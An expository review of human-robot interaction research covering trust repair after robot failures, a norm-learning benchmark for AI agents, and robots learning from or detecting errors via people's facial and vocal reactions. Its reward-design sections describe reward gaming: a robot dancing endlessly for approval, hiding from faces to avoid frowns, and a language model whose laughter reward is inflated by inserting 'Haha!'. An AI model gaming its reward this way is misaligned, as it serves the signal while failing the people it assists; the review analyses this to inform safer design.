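Trust repair is a robot's attempt to regain trust after a failure. It is usually an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. *Robots who goof*, a page from the University of Michigan School of Information, gives examples from an experiment in which a robot loaded the wrong boxes. Its apology was "I'm sorry I got the wrong box", and its denial was that it had picked the correct box and something else must have gone wrong.

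Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, who ran that experiment, later tested whether such statements keep working. In their "three strikes" study, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and tried to repair trust with one of the four strategies. According to the University of Michigan, none of the strategies fully restored trust after the third mistake. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that neither people's view of the robot's ability nor their view of its integrity fully recovered.

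This supports making the penalty for an action depend on earlier failures, but three failures is not a universal limit. The robot kept making mistakes, so people may not have had time to regain trust between them, and we don't know whether a month of good behaviour would have restored it. The repair strategies also didn't include making up for the mistakes. In a later online experiment with repeated violations, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective repair strategy. It increased trust and willingness to work with the robot again, and reduced discomfort.

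A robot may not regain a person's trust even after a single failure. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert of 22 studies, each of which included a group where the robot didn't try to repair trust. Esterwood and Robert concluded that regaining trust is difficult and that apologies don't always help.

Promises are especially risky. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which proposes a system for detecting and repairing robot failures, cites evidence that trust falls more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler repairs. If Ruth's robot promises not to interrupt again but doesn't store her request, the promise will make the next interruption worse.

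An explanation may take time to work. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot spent 30 seconds refusing to come and help. It told half of the players "I'm busy" and the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at several points.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
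|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop. It made more difference after the robot had started helping again, perhaps because players then had a reason to treat the refusal as an exception. A robot that measured only the first reaction would have found almost no benefit from explaining.

The result is less clear than it looks in the table. "I'm busy" is curt, so some of the difference may come from rudeness rather than the missing explanation. Players also filled in a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, and average scores fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without. The robot refused only once, so the study doesn't show whether a third good explanation would work as well as the first.

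In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested how a robot's apology, accompanied by a sad face, affected trust after a failure. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that showed its face on a small screen. It fetched foam bricks for them in one task and counted bricks in the other. In each task the robot succeeded and looked glad, then failed, then looked sad, apologised and asked for a second chance. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust in the fetching task was 76.5 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology. In the counting task it was 74.2, 54.1 and 61.8. The apology therefore recovered 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task.

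Naderi and colleagues varied the order of the tasks, so the lower figure may mean that a wrong count is harder to forgive, not that the apology became less effective with repetition. Every participant received the apology, so nobody knows how much trust would have returned without it.

After the apology in the fetching task, participants' ratings of the robot's warmth returned to the high 70s, while their ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. People found the robot pleasant again without believing that it would get the next delivery right. A robot that tracks trust as a single score would not detect this difference. The five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots trusted it even less after the apology in that task. Five people are too few to base a policy on, but their reaction fits the finding that apologies work better on people who trust easily.

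### Do people repay a robot's conduct?

People often return favours and hold grudges. If they do the same with robots, they may be more willing to make way for a robot that has waited patiently for them before.

In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue that trust between people is a mutual commitment that creates duties on both sides. On this view, a robot can't fulfil its side of that commitment. It can disappoint someone but can't betray them, because betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. They suggest that much research on trust in robots may be about reliance, the attitude people have to a dependable tool.

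They also accept that people project expectations onto robots and can react to a robot's breach much as they would to a person's. Ruth, for example, can feel snubbed by a robot that doesn't understand what a snub is. Reciprocity needs only these expectations and reactions.

The repair studies offer indirect support for the idea that people return a robot's favours. People were more willing to work again with a robot that compensated them, which looks like reciprocity, but they may also have expected more compensation next time or taken it as a sign of a better robot. An experiment could test this by letting people give something up to help a robot they would never meet again. If people the robot had treated well helped it more, that would be reciprocity. Until a designer has such evidence for a particular robot, it is safer to count bad conduct against the robot than to assume that good conduct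 earns it favours.

### Expectations from before the first meeting

A person's history with robots includes what they expected before meeting one. Syrdal (2018), in *The Impact of Social Expectations towards Robots on Human-Robot Interactions*, asked people whether they wanted to interact with robots as social equals, as things they controlled, or as pets. The participants then visited a house with robots that suggested breakfast, carried things and announced deliveries.

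In the first study, 12 people came about once a week. Those who had wanted a robot to be an equal tended to be keener to have such a robot themselves. The correlation was 0.87 after the first morning visit and 0.79 after the second, but 0.49 and 0.42 after two lunchtime visits. In the second study, nine people came twice a week, and the correlation was between 0.61 and 0.81 in all seven sessions where Syrdal measured it. How equal the robots had seemed in a session usually predicted this keenness less well.

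Feelings of closeness, by contrast, had little to do with people's initial expectations but rose with how equal the robots had seemed that day. The robots' conduct therefore mattered more for how close people felt than for whether they wanted a robot.

With so few people and so many correlations, the exact numbers mean little. Syrdal also points out that people who wanted an equal may simply have liked robots more. Either way, a poor rating in the first week may reflect something the robot did or what the person wanted all along. A robot that treats every low rating as a sign that it broke a norm will learn to avoid harmless actions. Recording people's expectations at the start would give it a baseline for later ratings.

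The first study also gives weak evidence that the same help can become less welcome over time. In one task, participants had to remember a list, and the robot could show them a quarter of it at a time. By the third trial, in week 8, they rated the task as reliably more frustrating and more rushed with the robot than without it, which they had not done in week 2. But the average gap in frustration grew only from 0.66 to 1.01 points, so the change could be due to chance.

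Studies of this length are rare because they are expensive. Syrdal's nine participants needed 18 one-hour sessions a week, plus time to set up and charge the robots, which stretched the project's resources to the limit. Among the experiments in this section with known durations, longer contact generally meant fewer people:

| Study | People | Contact with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 38 | One game of about 20 minutes |
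| Naderi and colleagues | 30 | One session of 90 to 120 minutes |
| Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad | 10 | Three sessions within a month |
| Syrdal, first study | 12 | Weekly sessions for two to three months |
| Syrdal, second study | 9 | Two sessions a week for four to six weeks |

Syrdal's thesis gives different lengths for its studies in different places, so this report gives ranges. Whichever lengths are right, both studies were too short to show whether someone who forgives a robot in the first month still does so after a year.

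### Learning a group's norms by joining it

So far, h has recorded one person's experience with a robot. A newcomer to a group can also use history to infer its rules. *NormGym*, the test with 50 arbitrary norms, measures how well AI agents infer such rules.

Each trial takes place on a grid that represents somewhere like a café or a clothing shop. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Between five and nine scripted agents pursue their own goals under the same hidden norm. Whenever anyone breaks it, a red X appears on them for one step. The norms come in four families:

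- Access norms (12) restrict where agents may go, for example by putting a door off limits.
- Procedure norms (11) govern how or when they may act, such as visiting a certain zone before sitting down.
- Coordination norms (16) are odd ways of queuing, such as in a zigzag.
- Allocation norms (11) determine who may use shared things, such as which group may sit where.

The rule that an agent must visit a zone before sitting shows again why c(s, a) is not enough. If two agents stand beside the same chair and only one has visited the zone, only that one may sit down.

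The newcomer agent has 200 steps to learn the norm, and at each step it records its belief about what the norm is. It then keeps its final belief and plays new episodes, half of them in a layout it has not seen. An episode counts as a joint success only if the agent completes both goals without any violations.

Claude Opus 5 did best, with 55.3% joint success in familiar layouts and 51.3% in new ones, so what it learned mostly carried over. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24%. The small open models scored between 0 and 3.3%. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, so the tasks themselves were not the obstacle.

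People scored 88%, but this exaggerates the average person's lead because the researchers counted only the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four attempted each norm.

The models learned most from breaking the norm themselves, less from seeing others break it, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents came closer 173 times without being sanctioned, and revised it only after being sanctioned itself.

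The models' memory may explain part of this. It kept every violation they had observed but only the last ten steps of everything else, so most of those 173 moves had dropped out of h by the end. Still, there were about three such moves per step, so h usually contained around 30 counterexamples, which was enough evidence for the model to reject its belief.

More experience didn't help much either. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions. Training on other norms from the same family helped a little, raising a small model's joint success from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

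The successes don't seem to come from blind copying. The researchers retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms it had followed perfectly, this time making all the other agents add an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still scored perfectly on six of the eight.

Violating social norms is a bad way for a robot to learn them. If apologies stop working after three mistakes, a robot that needs several violations to discover each local rule will lose people's trust before it learns to behave. It could instead learn by watching others, which harms nobody, but the models lack that skill. Real groups would also be harder to learn from than those in *NormGym*, where the norm never changes and every violation brings an immediate and unmistakable sanction.

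### The costs of remembering

A history that helps a robot behave well also records someone's private life. Ruth's log would show when she is on the phone, which tablets she takes and how often she loses her temper. The robot can reveal this through its behaviour as well as its files. It keeps her tablets private if it waits for a visitor to leave before mentioning them, but not if it announces that she has asked it not to discuss them in front of guests.

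Storing a summary instead of a log reduces the risk. To stop interrupting phone calls, the robot needs one rule and perhaps a count, and it can delete the recordings they came from. But then nobody can later check whether it understood Ruth correctly, for example if she had said "not now" and the robot stored "never".

Profiles also go out of date. A designer can make old evidence fade, as in the chess model, but different kinds of evidence should fade at different rates. Ruth's annoyance about Monday may be gone by Thursday, while her request should last until she withdraws it. In Syrdal's second study, how much people wanted robots to be their equals changed little between the first and last sessions (a correlation of 0.82). Choices of action in Xu and colleagues' survey were much less stable. It therefore makes sense to keep explicit requests, let estimates of mood fade quickly, and check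 preferences again from time to time.

Adaptation can also make a robot harder to predict. If the reminder robot interrupts Ruth's husband but not Ruth, a visitor who sees both won't know what to expect. Ruth may be puzzled, or even think the robot has broken down, if it goes quiet because an estimate has crossed a threshold she can't see. A robot that changes its behaviour only after a request, and confirms the change in a sentence, can't adjust as finely, but she will know what it will do during the next call.

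## Can people's facial and vocal reactions train a robot?

Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad's chess robot had to ask people how they felt. People's faces and voices can provide similar information without a questionnaire, and a robot might use them to learn which of its actions people like. Most attempts use reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over time it learns a policy (a way of choosing actions in each situation) that earns as much reward as possible. A programmer usually writes the reward formula in advance, such as +1 for each parcel delivered.

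A robot's reward can include a person's reactions. Churamani, Barros and colleagues (2020), in *Affect-Driven Modelling of Robot Personality for Collaborative Human-Robot Interactions*, built a two-part reward for NICO, a humanoid robot that bargained with people over how to split 100 points. One part depended on the split NICO offered, and the other on changes in its simulated mood, which followed the person's face and tone of voice. Thirty-one people bargained with NICO, but it had already learned its policy from recorded videos, random data and a formula for when people accept offers. The study therefore doesn't show that live reactions can teach a robot to bargain.

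The reaction can also replace the formula entirely, as in TAMER.

### TAMER: learning what the trainer approves of

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2008. A person watches a robot or a software agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent learns to predict this feedback. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, write the prediction for action a in state s as

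R(s, a) = w · Φ(s, a)

Here Φ is a list of numbers describing the situation and the action, and w is a list of weights. When the trainer gives feedback h, the agent adjusts the weights to shrink its error:

new w = w + α × (h − R(s, a)) × Φ(s, a)

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent predicted 0.2 and the trainer gives +1, the error is 0.8. With α = 0.1, the weight on a feature with value 1 rises by 0.08.

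The original TAMER then picks the action with the highest R(s, a) and doesn't plan ahead. According to *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018), this is because trainers already consider the long-term effects of what they see. For example, a trainer might approve when a robot turns towards the kitchen because they know the water is there.

A later version, VI-TAMER, treats feedback as a reward to accumulate. It picks the action with the highest Q(s, a), which satisfies

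Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

T is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum covers all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future feedback counts. When γ = 0, the formula reduces to the original TAMER.

The choice of γ can change what the robot does. Suppose Ruth's reminder robot is beside her with a glass of water. She would give it +1 for handing over the glass, which ends the task, and +0.5 each time it danced. With γ = 0, the robot hands over the glass. With γ = 0.9, dancing forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, so the robot keeps dancing and never hands over the glass. The same happens for any γ above 0.5.

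Ruth would presumably stop approving at some point. But in their survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) report that trainers tend to give more reward than punishment, which makes this kind of loop more likely.

Considering only immediate feedback avoids the loop, but this is harder to justify for smiles than for keypresses. A trainer who presses a key is judging the robot's behaviour. If Ruth smiles at the dance, she may just find it funny, and her smile doesn't show whether dancing was a good use of the robot's time.

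### Which action was the smile for?

People take time to react, so a robot has to work out which of its recent actions caused a reaction, a problem called credit assignment. TAMER uses a probability distribution for the delay between an action and the feedback on it. Each action's share of the credit is the probability that the feedback was a response to the period when that action took place.

Suppose the robot takes one second to give Ruth her lost glasses, takes another to turn round, and then starts vacuuming. Ruth puts the glasses on and smiles half a second after the vacuuming starts. If the robot attributes her smile to whatever it is doing at that moment, it will wrongly learn that she likes vacuuming.

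*Deep TAMER* (2017), a version that uses a neural network, compared two delay distributions. One treats every delay from 0.28 to 4 seconds as equally likely. The other is a gamma distribution that peaks at 0.28 seconds and makes long delays very unlikely. They would divide the credit for Ruth's smile as follows:

| Action | Time before the smile | Equal chances | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever came earlier | Over 2.5 s | 40% | Under 1% |
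| Returning the glasses | 1.5 to 2.5 s | 27% | 3% |
| Turning round | 0.5 to 1.5 s | 27% | 44% |
| Vacuuming | 0 to 0.5 s | 6% | 53% |

The gamma distribution gives most of the credit for Ruth's smile to the vacuuming, although she smiled because the robot had returned a lost object. The other distribution avoids that mistake but spreads the credit so widely that the robot learns little from one smile. Repetition helps if the robot does different things after returning lost objects, because then only returning them will reliably come before a smile. If it always vacuums afterwards, it may never learn which of the two Ruth likes.

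### Faces instead of keypresses

People press the feedback keys often at first and then much less. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether facial expressions could make up for the missing keypresses. They had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam use keypresses to train a character in a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros* for up to 15 minutes, while a camera recorded their faces. They kept the data from 498 visitors. Some visitors were falsely told that their expressions would also train the character, and some saw a leaderboard comparing them with friends or relatives in the same room.

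The researchers then trained a neural network to tell whether a person had pressed the key for good or bad, using two seconds of video centred on the keypress. Random guessing would be right about half the time. On people who were not in its training data, the network was right 66% of the time for visitors with neither the instruction about faces nor the leaderboard, 70% with only the instruction, 73% with only the leaderboard and 78% with both. Visitors in the last three groups also moved their faces more, so part of the improvement probably came from exaggerated expressions.

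To test whether a character could learn from faces alone, Li and colleagues replaced each keypress in the recorded games with the network's prediction. In the first three groups, the character did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the fourth, its score reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when it learned from whether each real keypress was positive or negative. Finishing a level is worth 100 points, so the character had not learned to play well either way.

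Even this modest result depended on help that a robot wouldn't have. The keypresses marked the moments when the network should analyse the face, whereas a robot would have to pick out the relevant two seconds from hours of someone talking, eating and watching television. The games were also recordings, so nobody was reacting to what the face-trained character had learned to do.

*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) similarly combines TAMER with people's tone of voice. The agent again learned from recorded sessions and didn't choose its own actions.

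### EMPATHIC: reactions from people who aren't teaching

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied people who were only watching, unlike the museum visitors, who knew they were training something. Their method first learns what people's reactions mean in a task where the rewards are known, then uses those reactions to learn a task.

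The researchers first recorded 17 people, mostly computer science students, watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care how it did. They knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but not that a machine would learn from those reactions.

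Software then measured the movements of each person's facial muscles and head. A neural network learned to estimate from these movements whether the taxi had just received +6, −1 or −5. The network had no information about the taxi's position or actions, so the researchers could later try it on a different task.

The next step was to infer the reward for each object. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three objects, and the method starts by treating them as equally likely. Suppose the taxi hits a parked car and, from the person's face, the network estimates a 60% chance that the reward was −5, 30% that it was −1 and 10% that it was +6. The two assignments in which a parked car is worth −5 then rise from 17% to 30% each. Those with −1 fall to 15% each, and those with +6 fall to 5% each. The method updates these probabilities in the same way after each further reaction.

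On recordings held back from training, the network ranked the objects significantly better than chance. The task is hard for people too. Six of the researchers watched the faces without knowing what the objects meant, and their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.21 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The best of them averaged 0.57.

Ten new people then watched a taxi that updated its estimate of the rewards from their facial reactions as it drove. With nine of them, it earned more than a taxi driving at random. With seven, its final best estimate was a set of rewards that leads to the best driving. Compared with the museum study, this is better evidence that a machine can learn from live reactions, but the sample was small and the taxi had only six possible sets of rewards to choose between.

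Finally, 14 of the original participants watched a physical robot arm that was supposed to put only cans in a recycling bin. The network used their reactions to score eight prepared sequences of movements. Averaged across participants, its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking. The mapping from faces to rewards therefore carried over to a new task, but the arm didn't learn anything, and the network had already been trained on these people's faces.

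Smiles were common but had little to do with whether something good or bad had happened. Frowns and nods were more informative. Cui and colleagues point out that several earlier studies had assumed a smile always means approval. They also found that people reacted to the $1 and $5 losses in much the same way, so a single expression might show that something went wrong but not how badly.

Reactions tended to start between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. People can see a crash coming, but TAMER's delay distributions assign feedback only to past actions. If Ruth winces as the robot reaches for a full cup, TAMER will attribute the wince to whatever the robot did before reaching.

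### Tutors that learn from children's faces

This method suits teaching because a bored or upset child is unlikely to learn much. In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues put an autonomous robot in preschool classrooms for two months with 34 children. Software estimated each child's engagement and valence (how positive their expression was) from their face. The robot used a weighted sum of the two as its reward to learn which ways of motivating each child worked best. According to Li and colleagues, the robot came to treat different children differently.

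That shows that the robot adapted, but not that the children learned more. Park, Grover and colleagues provide better evidence in *A Model-Free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*. Their reading robot adapted to each child using verbal and nonverbal signs of emotion. They report that children who used it were more engaged, and learned and remembered more of the target words, than children in the other groups. Vocabulary is a useful outcome to measure because a robot can't improve it just by getting children to smile. However, the robot used several kinds of signal, so the result doesn't show how much the children's facial expressions contributed.

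### What 2025 and 2026 have added

The main ideas were in place by 2021. More recent studies have tried safer ways for robots to learn and other signals to learn from, and have tested whether people think better of a robot that reads emotions.

To spare people the robot's trial and error, Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, use offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from existing recordings. Five people played draughts against a robot that chose its facial expression and the difficulty of the game at random. The reward for each choice was

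reward = (game score + 2 × emotion score) / 3

The game score is +1 when the person is losing and −1 when they are winning. The emotion score is positive for a happy face and negative for an angry one, and its size increases with the number of peaks in skin conductance, a sign of arousal. With one peak, the emotion score is 0.63 or −0.63. The robot's reward is then 0.09 if the person is happy and winning, and −0.09 if they are angry and losing, so the person's mood slightly outweighs the game.

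The robot can face 18 situations and choose among 9 actions in each, and the recordings contain only 232 steps, or about 1.4 per combination on average. Chu and colleagues compared six algorithms by how accurately they estimated the total reward in the recorded games. The best was off by 0.23, compared with a true average of −1.36. They did not test the learned policies on people, so we don't know whether anyone would enjoy playing against a robot that uses them.

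*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used brain signals instead of facial reactions. Software turned the signals into a reward for a simulated arm that moved objects around obstacles. The arm did much better than with a sparse reward from the task alone, and about as well as with a detailed hand-written one. This method could suit someone who already wears a headset to control a prosthesis, but it wouldn't suit an airport cleaning robot, because passengers can't be expected to wear headsets.

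People can also give a robot explicit feedback. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), children teach a robot by telling it whether its answers are right. This takes effort, but the robot doesn't have to interpret a smile, and the teaching is part of the children's own lesson.

Vision-language models can now describe a person's emotions in words instead of choosing from a few labels. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a robot used such a model to tailor its apologies after failures. People trusted it less than a robot that hadn't failed, and not significantly more than one that ignored their emotions. The robot wasn't learning from people's reactions, but the result suggests that a richer description of someone's feelings doesn't automatically lead to a better response.

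### More smiles or fewer frowns?

A designer who trusts these signals still has to decide how the robot should use them. The robot could maximise positive reactions, or it could do its job as well as possible while keeping negative reactions below a limit. The second option treats people's displeasure as a constraint, like the constraints in a planner.

Suppose Ruth is due to take her heart tablet, and the robot has learned these probabilities, which are invented:

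| Action | Ruth smiles | Ruth frowns | Helps her take the tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a joke | 70% | 5% | No |
| Remind her once | 10% | 30% | Probably |
| Remind her every minute | 2% | 90% | Almost certainly |

A robot that maximises Ruth's smiles tells her a joke, while one that aims only to get her to take her tablet nags her every minute. If the second robot must also keep the chance of a frown below 40%, it reminds her once, which is what most people would want. The limit works here because the robot gains nothing by making Ruth happier once it has met the limit.

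Adding a task reward to the reward for smiles might also work, but only if it measures what the robot is meant to achieve. Chu and colleagues want their robot to help people get better at games, yet neither part of its reward measures improvement. The robot could score well by keeping a losing player cheerful without teaching them anything.

*Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rewarded chatbots when users typed laughter such as "ha" or "lol", and these chatbots became extremely supportive and cheerful compared with others. Such cheerfulness doesn't help someone who needs to hear that they have made a mistake, even if it is pleasant. Laughs and smiles are a more sensible reward for Reeti, a joke-telling robot that Akalin and Loutfi describe, because its job is to amuse people.

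Laughter can be a poor measure even of humour. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) trained a language model with a reward based on how likely a second model, acting as the audience, was to laugh next. In separate tests, adding "Haha!" to a reply typically made laughter several hundred times more likely. Laughter from the other speaker also raised the score, whatever the reply. Larson fixed most of this by deleting laughter from the audience model's input, but some emoji and "xD" still raised the score. The trained model hadn't discovered these tricks itself. A robot rewarded for people's laughter might get a similar benefit by laughing at its own jokes, since laughter is contagious.

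A limit can also be too low. If it were 20% in the example, the robot would never remind Ruth about her tablet. Some useful actions, such as correcting a pupil, will always get a few frowns, so the limit has to allow for them. It should probably also depend on what is at stake, because people's faces may not show this. In the taxi experiment, faces looked much the same after a $5 loss as after a $1 loss.

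The robot could also meet the limit by staying where it can't see anyone's face, so designers should treat a missing reaction as unknown, not as a sign that the person is content. *Breaking the 15% Barrier* (2026), which describes a robot that starts conversations in response to nonverbal cues, is similarly cautious. It treats smiles and laughter as rough signs that an interaction is going well, not as direct measurements of what someone feels.

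## Can a robot tell from people's reactions that it has made a mistake?

Detecting a mistake from people's reactions is simpler than learning from them, because the robot only has to recognise that something has gone wrong, rather than work out how much people liked each action. When a robot does something unexpected, people nearby tend to glance at it, frown, laugh or say something. A classifier, which is software that sorts inputs into categories, can treat these reactions as a sign of a mistake.

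People can detect mistakes that the robot's own sensors miss. A packing robot may grip, carry and release a jar of nuts without a fault but put it in the box for office supplies, and the person who wanted the nuts packed with the food can see the problem. If a robot can use people's reactions, its designers also don't have to list every possible mistake in advance. In the *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), research teams try to detect a robot's errors during a conversation from the other person's behaviour.

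### Rare mistakes and false alarms

Suppose a robot performs 1,000 actions a day and gets 10 of them wrong. Its classifier raises an alarm after 90% of the mistakes, but also after 10% of the correct actions. These numbers are invented:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Correct action | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right 90% of the time, but only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8%, follow an actual mistake. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to raise a false alarm after fewer than 1% of correct actions. Accuracy is also misleading here, because a classifier that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time.

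Researchers usually have the robot make mistakes much more often than this, so that they have enough to study. If 27% of the robot's actions were mistakes, about 77% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. A detector that works well in the laboratory can raise too many false alarms to be useful in a home where the robot rarely makes mistakes.

The robot can reduce false alarms by checking people's reactions against its own sensors. Suppose the sensors also indicate a mistake in 8 of the 9 real cases but in only 5 of the 99 false alarms. If the robot responds only when both indicate a mistake, it responds 13 times and is right 8 times, but it misses two mistakes instead of one.

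### An arm that checks with the person

*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot arm that combines facial reactions and speech to detect its mistakes while it works with someone. Software tracks the person's facial muscles and raises an alarm if more than half of the last four seconds looks like a reaction to a mistake. A language model also picks out remarks that might be reactions to a mistake. The system ignores an alarm unless the arm is moving or has moved in the last three seconds.

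If the alarm passes that check, the arm pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person says no, it apologises and carries out a pre-programmed recovery. If they say yes, the face detector becomes less sensitive for a while.

Twenty-eight people tested the arm by building a bench with it and then having it pack food and office supplies into separate boxes. In each task, the arm made two planned mistakes, such as picking up the wrong pipe. Half of the participants used the full system. The others used the same arm without reaction detection, so it registered a mistake only when they reported it.

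Using both reactions and spoken reports, the full system caught every mistake that participants noticed. The comparison system also caught them all in the assembly task, but only 91.7% in the packing task. Reactions accounted for only 38.5% of the full system's detections in assembly and 53.8% in packing. People reported the other mistakes aloud, perhaps sometimes before the classifier had enough facial data to detect a reaction.

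The full system also detected mistakes faster, taking an average of 9.0 seconds in assembly, compared with 11.2 seconds for the other system. In packing, the averages were 4.8 and 6.7 seconds. Some of this gain came from people speaking up sooner, perhaps because the arm's questions encouraged them to. The researchers also counted a mistake as detected when a reaction raised an alarm, before the person had confirmed that anything was wrong.

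Participants were more satisfied with how the full system handled mistakes, giving it a median of 6.25 out of 7 compared with 5. They liked the questions that false alarms prompted, and one said the questions made the robot feel like a teammate. Stiber and colleagues don't report how many of these questions there were. The session also lasted only about 50 minutes, and people might feel differently if they heard 99 needless questions a day.

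### When people show nothing

The arm could use spoken reports when a person's face revealed too little. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) tested how much a robot could learn from a person's face and head alone. They recorded 40 people in 240 conversations with Furhat, a robot head that explained recipes. Furhat made four kinds of scripted mistake: interrupting, saying too much, saying too little and making irrelevant comments.

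After replying to each of the robot's remarks, participants pressed a button to say whether the remark was a mistake. This is a strength of the study, because people don't always see a planned mistake as a mistake, and an outside observer may misjudge what they thought. Participants marked 27.2% of about 2,600 exchanges as mistakes.

The researchers trained neural networks on the moments in each exchange when the person's face moved most. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen mistake a higher score than a randomly chosen correct exchange. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best model scored 0.48. The same method reached 0.78 on short online clips of people who looked either obviously confused or neutral, so it could recognise strong expressions, but that test used only about 28 clips.

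People did little better. Seventeen raters watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and classified 56% of them correctly. Since only six contained a mistake, answering "no mistake" every time would have been right 70% of the time. The raters also agreed with one another no more than they would have by chance.

The raters saw the whole exchange, so the most likely explanation is that participants' faces and bodies often gave no clear sign of a mistake. Participants may have expected mistakes, and Furhat never responded to their displeasure, so they had little reason to show it. The button also gave them another way to complain. But neither the raters nor the models had audio of participants' replies, which may have contained signs that their faces did not.

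### When the robot misreads the reaction

A person may also react in a way that the robot's camera or software fails to pick up. *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a different view of the face would help. Participants wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at their chin and cheeks, while a webcam filmed them from the front. They watched 30 short videos, of which 10 showed a robot failing, 10 a person failing and 10 nothing going wrong.

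The researchers analysed data from 25 of the 30 participants, excluding the others for problems such as large earrings that shook in front of the cameras. Software reconstructed each person's facial and head movements from the neck images, and a classifier then predicted whether the person was reacting to a failure.

The classifier that used neckband data was right 65.8% of the time on people who were not in its training data, compared with 60.6% for one that used facial measurements from the webcam. Always answering "no failure" would have been right about 58% of the time, because that share of the frames was neutral. The neckband's advantage suggests that the usual webcam measurements miss some of what people's faces show, but the gap was no larger than the typical variation between test groups.

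The neckband classifier's average success rate across the two categories was 66.7%, which would be far too low for the robot with 1,000 actions a day. If the classifier caught two thirds of the mistakes and wrongly flagged a third of the correct actions, it would raise about 7 real alarms and 330 false ones each day.

Accuracy rose to 84.7% when the researchers trained a separate model for each person on 5% of that person's data. This could mean that people have their own ways of reacting, which a household robot could learn. But the researchers chose the 5% at random from a single session, so it probably included moments from the same reactions used for testing. Testing on reactions from another day would show whether the model had learned something lasting about the person.

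### When the reaction is about something else

In a public place, people also react to their friends, their phones and passers-by. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for six hours a day over about three weeks. The robot made planned mistakes at random, such as leaving out the coffee capsule, as well as unplanned ones.

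The recordings cover 49 people and 39 interactions, 13 of them with groups. Two researchers annotated how people behaved during the robot's mistakes and during the rest of each interaction. They did not train a classifier, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with the other studies.

People visibly reacted to 42 of the 43 mistakes, but many of their reactions were also common when nothing had gone wrong:

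| Behaviour | Share of mistakes | Share of interactions, outside mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the reaction to a mistake typically lasted seconds, while an interaction lasted about five minutes. People probably smiled more often per minute around mistakes. Even so, a robot that took every smile as a sign of a mistake would have been wrong at least once in most interactions. Grimacing and helping were much better signs, but each followed fewer than half of the mistakes.

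Groups spoke an average of 68.6 sentences per interaction, compared with 3.1 for people on their own, and far more of their talk had nothing to do with the robot. But someone gave details about the problem for 96% of the mistakes that groups saw, compared with 15% of those that people saw alone. A robot that could follow the conversation might therefore learn more from a group, but one that relied on counting laughs would do worse.

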